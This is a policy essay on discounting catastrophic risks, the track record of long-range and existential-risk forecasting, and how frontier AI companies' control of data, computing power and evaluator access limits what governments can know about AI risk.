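There is a serious argument for discounting future harm, which is that money spent preventing it could be invested instead. If $131 billion can earn 7% a year, it will grow to $1 trillion in 30 years. A government that spent more than $131 billion today to prevent a $1 trillion loss in 30 years would therefore leave people in the future worse off than if it had invested the money for them. The argument works only if the government makes the investment, its successors leave the fund alone, and money can make up for the harm, which it cannot do for people who have died.

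### The rates now in use

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when they propose significant public spending, and should also use it to appraise regulations. The Treasury revised its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The main rate is now 3%, and the government will reassess it every five years, according to the University of York (2026). One of the two leaders of an independent review works at the university. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

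Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) shows how much judgement goes into a discount rate. They lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised the elasticity to 1.25, which gives about 2.4% with the same pure time preference. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of a severe economic collapse is a reason to save more for the future. The result was 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and international guidance. Finally, they added 1 percentage point because a typical public project brings its largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need them least.

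By contrast, protection against disasters, such as a pandemic programme, may produce little benefit in most years and a great deal when society is in trouble. For such projects, Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of only 1.5%, if the Treasury agreed in each case. Both this rate and the standard one would fall for later years, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in the long run. Under their schedules, a $1 trillion loss in 100 years would count as about $78 billion in a standard appraisal and about $339 billion in an appraisal of disaster protection.

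A programme to prevent an AI catastrophe looks like a good candidate for the lower discount rate. Its supporters would still have to show that it was likely to work, which is harder than choosing the rate.

The old British allowance for catastrophe raised the discount rate, so the greater the danger, the less the future counted. This makes sense for a bridge, which is worth nothing if a catastrophe destroys the society that uses it, but it makes no sense for a project that would prevent the catastrophe.

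The Treasury's February 2026 guidance set a lower discount rate, 1.5%, for effects on life and health, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. A health benefit 30 years away was counted at 64% of its value, compared with 36% for other benefits. Freeman and Groom wanted to end the separate rate and raise the money value of health by about 2% a year. The two methods give similar answers, but an official who adopted the standard rate and forgot to raise the value of health would give future deaths far too little weight.

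Pure time preference is the part of the formula most disputed on moral grounds. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of climate change for the British government, concluded that using it was indefensible when a policy would move wealth irreversibly from future people to present ones. The Treasury responded by requiring a second calculation without it for projects lasting more than 50 years. Freeman and Groom would replace that calculation with the undiscounted effects, so that ministers could discuss fairness openly. Their proposal is clearer in principle, but a busy minister may look only at the headline figure, and dropping the second calculation would remove an alternative to it.

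In the United States, agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House guidance on analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, they discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. The lower rate reflects returns on government bonds, and the higher rate reflects the average return on private investment before tax. Agencies may also test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on future generations. A 2023 revision cut the main rate to 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to restore the 2003 version.

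High discount rates are only part of the explanation. Using a 4% interest rate, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on disaster preparedness was worth $15. At 7% it would be worth about $11, still an excellent return. An honest appraisal at either rate would have recommended more preparedness, so the obstacle in that case was political.

### Can a tail risk overwhelm the discount rate?

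The Ramsey formula assumes that people will be richer in the future, but a catastrophe could make them poorer. If consumption fell by 2% a year, Freeman and Groom's figures for time preference and elasticity would give a discount rate of 0.5% + (1.25 × −2%), or −2%. A $1 trillion loss after 30 years of this decline would count as about $1.8 trillion today, because the people who suffered it would be much poorer than people are now.

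The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss from some risks has no upper limit, in which case no discount rate can make it small. He called this the dismal theorem.

How much weight an extreme outcome should get depends on how fast probability falls compared with how fast harm grows as outcomes get worse. Worse outcomes are usually less likely, but when data are scarce, assessors do not know how widely outcomes can vary. If they account for this uncertainty, the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than in a bell curve. Economists call this a fat tail. People also value each remaining pound more as they approach ruin, and in the equations economists commonly use, that value rises without limit.

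Suppose each step up in severity makes a harm ten times worse. If each step is also 20 times less likely than the one before, it adds half as much expected harm, and the total approaches a finite limit. If each step is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit as more steps are included. Discounting at 7% a year for a century divides the expected harm at every step by about 870, but in the second case, going ten steps further up in severity multiplies it by 1,024, which more than offsets the discount.

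Weitzman recognised that no government can act on an infinite number. An assessor can make the total finite by capping how bad the worst outcome could be, but the answer then depends heavily on that cap, which nobody knows how to measure.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra pound rises without limit as people approach ruin. If either condition fails, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again. The second condition also implies that society should give up almost everything to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything, but people accept small risks of death for modest benefits. Nordhaus also pointed out that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go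 wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the evidence grew more alarming.

Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions and that a finance ministry can't use it to decide how much to spend. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds. When the worst outcomes are bad enough, an appraisal may depend more on their probability than on the discount rate. Nordhaus's argument that governments can respond in time is also weaker for AI, because they could not respond after a permanent loss of control.

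Freeman and Groom accept some of this. They advise against relying on standard discounting for irreversible changes such as extinction. They prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open, much as Arrow and Fisher did for wilderness.

### Climate change, AI and the ten-year horizon

Most of the debate about discounting developed around climate change, and AI is a different kind of long-horizon risk. Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compares the two on eight attributes, including scientific certainty, timing, accountability and cost. Ojanen finds that climate change involves a clearer conflict between generations and so might be harder to govern. Both could cause irreversible changes, if the climate passes a tipping point or people build advanced AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. Ojanen recommends precaution for both.

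The point about generations is persuasive. The benefits of cutting emissions today go largely to other people, many of them not yet born. AI safeguards could protect many of the people who would pay for them, which gives those people a self-interested reason to act. But this does not mean AI will be easier to govern. If Jacobs and Matthews are right that doubt matters more than impatience, scientific agreement is a great political advantage, and climate policy has much more of it than AI policy does. A voter can accept that an AI catastrophe might come within a lifetime and still doubt that any proposed safeguard would prevent it.

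If serious harm from AI could arrive within ten years, as some forecasts imply, the choice of discount rate matters much less than the estimate of how likely the harm is. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% cuts the present value of a $1 trillion loss in ten years by less than 40%, while lowering the loss's probability from 1% to 0.1% cuts the expected loss by 90%. An official who gives such a harm little weight must therefore think that it is unlikely or that little can be done about it, and should have to defend that view directly.

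Ten years still covers two or three US presidential elections, and the president who pays for a safeguard will probably have left office before anyone knows whether it was needed. A nearer date may help win support, as it did in the pension experiment, but if that date passes without harm, voters will have one more reason to doubt the next warning.

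## How accurate have long-range forecasts and early warnings been?

Few researchers have checked how often long-range predictions are right, which voters would need to know to decide whether a warning that did not come true is a reason to doubt the next one. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, and others were precise but hard to check because the relevant facts were difficult to find. The forecasters also rarely put a number on how confident they were.

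A 1980 forecast predicted that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion. The forecast looks good, but the forecaster gave no range, so nobody can tell whether an error of that size should have been surprising.

### Scoring a forecast

If a forecast includes a probability, researchers can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score:

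Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a country will test a nuclear weapon within five years. The score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the test takes place and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it does not. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so anyone whose average is above 0.25 would have done better to say 50% each time.

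It is hard to judge a forecaster's skill from one result. Forecasts made with 90% confidence should be wrong about one time in ten, so a single failure may be bad luck, and it takes dozens of forecasts to tell luck from judgement. Weather forecasters get a result every day, but an adviser who makes a 30-year forecast at 35 gets the result at 65, too late to learn from it.

Feedback is even weaker when the event is rare. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Over 30 years, those figures imply a 26% chance and a 3% chance. If no catastrophe happens in that time, an official who initially thought each adviser equally likely to be right should now think there is only a 57% chance that the calmer one was. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*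 that nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 was 5%, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

The Brier score also adds little penalty for assigning a far lower probability to a rare disaster that then happens. A forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1% scores just under 1.00, although the second probability is a tenth of the first. Logarithmic scoring, which takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it where the aim is to discourage forecasters from missing cataclysms.

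### Forecasts checked after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, asked forecasters how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion within the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

The table shows average Brier scores. The final column is for a simple rule that assigns every country a probability equal to the actual frequency of change over the period. The rule is hard to beat because no forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

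| Topic | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes became less accurate over longer periods, but they still had some value at 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country later declared itself a nuclear power, and 9% to the others. Specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no equally firm account of why borders move. If they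 are right, expertise helps most when experts have a tested theory of what causes the event, which nobody yet has for loss of control over AI.

These results deserve caution. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was relatively calm. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. On that scale, an official who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% chance and one who thinks it has a 4% chance would both round to zero.

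The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. Proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%, and the specialists scored better because no war happened. If a war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. A good record from years without a catastrophe can therefore belong to the forecasters who thought one least likely.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that technology forecasts also become less accurate as their time horizon lengthens. Of the nine features of past forecasts it tested, only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones and were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen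 at all. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too early as too late, so officials cannot correct the predicted dates by adding a fixed number of years.

Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields, though Fye and colleagues could not explain why. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) examined a 1967 list of 100 innovations that its authors thought very likely by 2000. Reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, compared with about 80% of those on computers and communication. This is somewhat encouraging for AI forecasting, but the list predicted which inventions would arrive, and governments assessing risks also need to know how those inventions will affect people.

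### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied this kind of forecasting to threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that were usually settled within two years.

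Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists for a second round of debate, and everyone forecast again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study of whether faster science is worth the danger, treats the results as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, while accepting that they may be wrong.

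The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. Participants could also earn money for persuasive arguments.

The overall figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), and the AI figures come from a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. "Catastrophe" here means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

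| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence to support what they already thought, because they ran little risk of being proved wrong on distant questions. One piece of evidence is that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

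However, the debate may have been poor. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges, and one usually waited more than a week for a reply. Another wanted calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The result is good evidence that a written debate among busy strangers will not settle a dispute about AI risk, but weaker evidence that no debate could settle one.

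Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. The survey defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. The specialists' figure was still six times as high, so most of the dispute must be about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

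Both sets of numbers are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement worry about AI, so the specialists were probably more alarmed than their fields as a whole. The wording of a question also affects the estimates. When the institute separately surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought practised forecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested how much less.

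Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the superforecasters. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI specialists, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the specialists, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting together. Their advantage may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's opinions rather than skill at predicting the future.

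Despite their disagreements, the two groups broadly agreed about what to do next. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both gave AI the largest share. A minister deciding whether to fund more work on AI safety would have had an answer without first deciding which group was right about the probability.

### What the near-term questions revealed

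By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions. It published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of language models, and the last is a mathematics competition for the world's best school students, in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

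| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance would have received a Brier score of about 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. One who gave it 8.6% would have received about 0.84, which is also very bad.

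The specialists' better results on these four questions are limited evidence that they are also right about the danger from AI. All four questions depended on the rapid improvement of the same kind of system, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The specialists also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. People who expect every technology to advance quickly would produce this pattern, and would be right about AI without any special insight into it.

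Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or trends that continued. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which suggests that governments relying on a single adviser would get better forecasts by combining several.

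The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlation between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their views on distant risk was close to zero for every risk it examined. The most and least accurate forecasters held much the same range of opinions about 2100, so near-term accuracy did not show whose long-range views to trust, as the institute had hoped it would. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

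### Forecasting general AI

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts to track how their views change. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century". The experts broadly agreed on the overall picture but differed widely on particular events. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, while another quarter gave 30%.

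*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND of methods for predicting AGI, discusses the panel. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed and checked it.) The most basic problem it identifies is that no predictions about AGI have been settled, so forecasters cannot use them to learn how accurate they are. Benchmarks might serve as milestones, but scores on the leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years. A few mathematical models of AI progress greatly influence investors and officials, but unlike climate models, they have no independent body that routinely looks for their faults.

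Forecasts also depend on how the milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of human labour it was 2116. Some gap is reasonable, because employers must adopt a machine before it replaces anyone, but 69 years seems too long for adoption alone to explain. Even with the definition fixed, a change of wording could move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Officials who quote an expert date for AGI therefore need to say which question the experts answered.

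Betting and forecasting websites react faster than surveys, but few people will tie up money for decades, and a site has to define AGI narrowly enough to settle the bet, which probably makes its dates earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues see similar moves in surveys and mathematical models, and think the agreement strengthens the case that AGI is nearer than people once believed. The direction seems right, but the methods are not fully independent, since the people behind them read each other's work and react to the same new AI models. A forecast that moves about 37 years in six years is also a poor basis for a plan that depends on one date. The review therefore advises officials to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than to pick a year.

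A more important gap for ministers is that a forecast, such as a 20% chance of some event, does not show whether any policy would make the event less likely. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the probability would change under a particular investment or treaty. Such questions are more useful but harder to score, because the government will adopt only one of the policies and nobody will see the results of the others.

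### The Delphi method

Where nobody can score the answers, governments often want a careful summary of expert opinion instead. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method for this in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the US National Academies, and it is still in wide use. In its standard form it has four steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel of experts and write a questionnaire.
2. The experts answer separately and anonymously, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person in the room.
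3. The organisers summarise the answers and the reasons, and send the summary to the whole panel.
4. The experts reconsider and answer again. The organisers may repeat the process until opinions settle.

A variant called the Policy Delphi tries to map disagreements instead of producing a consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used it in 2024 to study the future of AI governance in Europe (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They tested their questions at a workshop in Brussels, then invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 answered the second. Twelve of them answered both, so 29 people took part in total.

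In the first round, the experts rated how likely and how desirable each statement was, on scales from 1 to 5. One statement was that the EU would set up citizen panels or similar ways for the public to take part in AI governance. The experts also ranked risks and explained their answers in writing. The second round asked about specific policies that had emerged from the first. To measure agreement, the researchers added up the share of answers at one end of the scale, such as "likely" and "very likely". More than 80% counted as high consensus, more than 70% as medium and more than 60% as low. With 19 experts, two changed answers could turn a high consensus into a medium one.

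The experts broadly agreed that whether European AI rules stay useful will depend more on how well authorities apply and enforce them than on their scope or technical detail. They also thought that several of the most desirable policies, including greater citizen participation, were among the less likely. This gap between desirability and likelihood is the study's most useful result, because it would not have shown up in answers to a single question about the future. A minister who hears that experts expect little public involvement might wrongly assume that they oppose it.

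Ojanen and colleagues departed from the standard Delphi method by giving the second-round panel only general findings from the first, without asking anyone to revise an earlier answer. They had good reasons, since they wanted new people to join and a range of views. But the study therefore cannot show whether experts change their minds when they see each other's arguments, which is the main attraction of Delphi. The tournament did test this, and few experts changed their minds. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, so the panel also provides little evidence of how companies see the rules. Agreement within any panel shows what its members think, but a government still needs a record of past forecasts to know how often such people are right.

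### False alarms and missed dangers

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is good evidence of how governments come to ignore correct warnings, but it cannot show what share of warnings are correct. It chose hazards that had proved real, such as asbestos, and then looked back for the first people to notice them. The same search would find early warnings about climate change, but would never find a forgotten warning about something harmless. This selection gives the impression that warnings are usually right and governments usually ignore them, while officials who fear overreacting often point to scares that came to nothing.

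In a second volume, from 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a danger that did not exist. Most of the claims did not hold up. In some cases the danger was real, in others scientists were still undecided, and in others the government had never regulated the danger or had exchanged one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner counted only four genuine false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight.

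The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do serious harm. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare nerve disorder linked to the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner found that the harm from the other three false alarms was mainly economic.

The finding of only 4 false alarms among 88 alleged ones is a strong reply to critics of precaution, because most of their examples turned out to be poor. But the 88 cases were alleged mistakes rather than a sample of all warnings, so 4 in 88 is not the rate at which warnings in general prove false. Leaving out alarms that led to no regulation makes sense in a study of regulation, but it removes many of the warnings that officials rightly dismissed. Some of the undecided cases may also prove to be false alarms.

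A true rate requires a list of warnings made before anyone knows the outcome. Tetlock's forecasts provide a small one. The results below come from the published counts, treating any probability above 50% as a "warning" and combining all three time horizons.

| Forecasters | Warnings that proved false | Actual changes they warned of |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 23% | 74% |
| Others, on nuclear weapons | 45% | 41% |
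| Border specialists | 24% | 37% |
| Others, on borders | 27% | 34% |

Roughly a quarter of the specialists' warnings were false on both topics. But nuclear specialists warned of about three-quarters of the changes that happened, while border specialists warned of just over a third. An official who looked only at false alarms would have thought the two groups equally reliable.

A government can catch more real dangers by acting on probabilities well below 50%, but it will also act on more false alarms. If a safeguard costs 10 and would fully prevent a loss of 100, it is worth buying whenever the chance of harm is above 10%, even though most such warnings will be false alarms. That calculation omits the effect on trust. As Tetlock and colleagues observe, experts who raise false alarms too often lose credibility, and officials who paid for nine unnecessary safeguards may have left office or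 may not be believed when the tenth warning is correct.

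## How do large technology firms affect what governments can know?

Government officials rarely have the same evidence about AI as the companies that build it, which makes it harder for them to tell a correct warning from a false alarm. Every industry has trade secrets, but the information gap is especially large in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). The few companies that build these systems also have most of the computers, specialists and money needed to study them.

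Universities once did much more of this work. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies built 91% of notable models in 2025, which suggests that they have kept their lead. This is not necessarily a fall from 96%, because notable models are not always among the largest.

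### What companies know and what they publish

The oil company ExxonMobil is the best-documented case of a firm whose own long-range forecasts contradicted its public statements. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method of comparison, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, and they were at least as good as forecasts by independent scientists. Yet in 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or "sheer speculation".

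ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew, and its scientists did publish some of their work in journals. Governments could also get equally good forecasts from universities and their own agencies, so they still had other evidence when the company's statements added doubt. An AI company that behaved the same way could do more damage, because officials would have fewer independent results to check its statements against. But ExxonMobil's scientists could rely on well-tested physics, while no AI company has an equally firm theory of loss of control, so an AI company may have no accurate forecast to hide.

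A company can also mislead the government while publishing only true results. Suppose a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each independent test and a dangerous one has a 50% chance (both numbers are invented). The company publishes five passes. If it ran only five tests, that result is about 19 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If it ran ten and withheld five failures, the full result is about 165 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. An official who sees only the five passes cannot tell whether the company withheld failures.

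Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a much milder example, in which the problem was the wording. One section estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters to governments because faster research leaves them less time to respond. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but equally with 1.4, which would be far less urgent.

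In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR also noted that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published. The conclusion may still have been right, but no government could have confirmed it from the published text.

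Companies disclose little about what goes into their models, as well as what comes out. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a university research centre that rates AI developers on openness, gave OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. This lack of disclosure makes it harder for testers to tell when a model has memorised the answers to a test.

### The cost of checking

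Climate scientists could make their own forecasts because governments paid for the computers and models. Governments would find it much harder to afford to repeat an AI company's work. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016, and they expected the largest to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At that growth rate, a public laboratory that could just afford to repeat the largest run in one year would need almost 14 times as much money to repeat the largest run three years later.

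Computing power is also concentrated in a few places. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. According to estimates cited by the Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries combined. The US share is a poor guide to what the US government can do, because a company's computers are not available to a federal agency that wants to run a test. Most other governments are in a weaker position. The Panel describes them as dependent on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit.

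A government can test a model without training one, and although most tests cost far less than training, some of the most important are still expensive. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, to give dangerous help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that such experiments need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. OpenAI therefore ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results.

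The review lasted several weeks and led OpenAI to change its final procedure. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The review was a useful check but weaker than replication, because a reviewer can spot a badly designed experiment but may miss a result that a second team would have failed to reproduce.

### Pay and research money

A public body with enough computers would still need people who could use them well. In 2025 the US government's main pay scale stopped at $195,200, while job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic often offered researchers more than $300,000, excluding shares. Governments can make exceptions to their pay scales for scarce skills, and some people accept lower pay because they want to do public work. But a government that relies on people willing to accept less may struggle to replace them when they leave.

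The difference in research budgets is even larger. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because the company figure is global and includes spending on products. Still, companies pay for so much of the research that they can affect the evidence by choosing which questions to fund, without interfering with results.

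Evaluators get much of their money from the companies they evaluate. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it might lose work elsewhere if a finding made customers more cautious. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

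Some evaluators refuse payment from the companies whose models they assess. METR takes none for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has other funding, including commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. But evaluators that refuse payment still depend on companies for access. An evaluator that offends a company may not get access to its next model, and very few other companies develop frontier AI.

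### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after details of the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face became public, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded evaluators", as the industry calls them, should be able to see a model during training, read internal documents and talk to staff, whereas earlier evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release.

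Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the two arrangements with the terms that OpenAI described in 2025.

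| | OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | METR at Anthropic, late 2026 | OpenAI's embedded assessors, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI gives deeper access when it considers this necessary | Anthropic gives METR access similar to an employee's | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a limited scope |
| Who can redact? | OpenAI reviews the text before publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
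| Who can delay or block publication? | OpenAI can refuse approval | Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Both arrangements of late 2026 give evaluators more freedom than the 2025 terms did. The most important change at Anthropic is the absence of a veto, which Boero (2026) makes the main point of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A delay in publication can be reasonable, since a company may need time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. One of the principles OpenAI published in September is based on this reasoning, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. But if the delay outlasts a model's release, officials learn about the weakness too late to influence the decision to release it.

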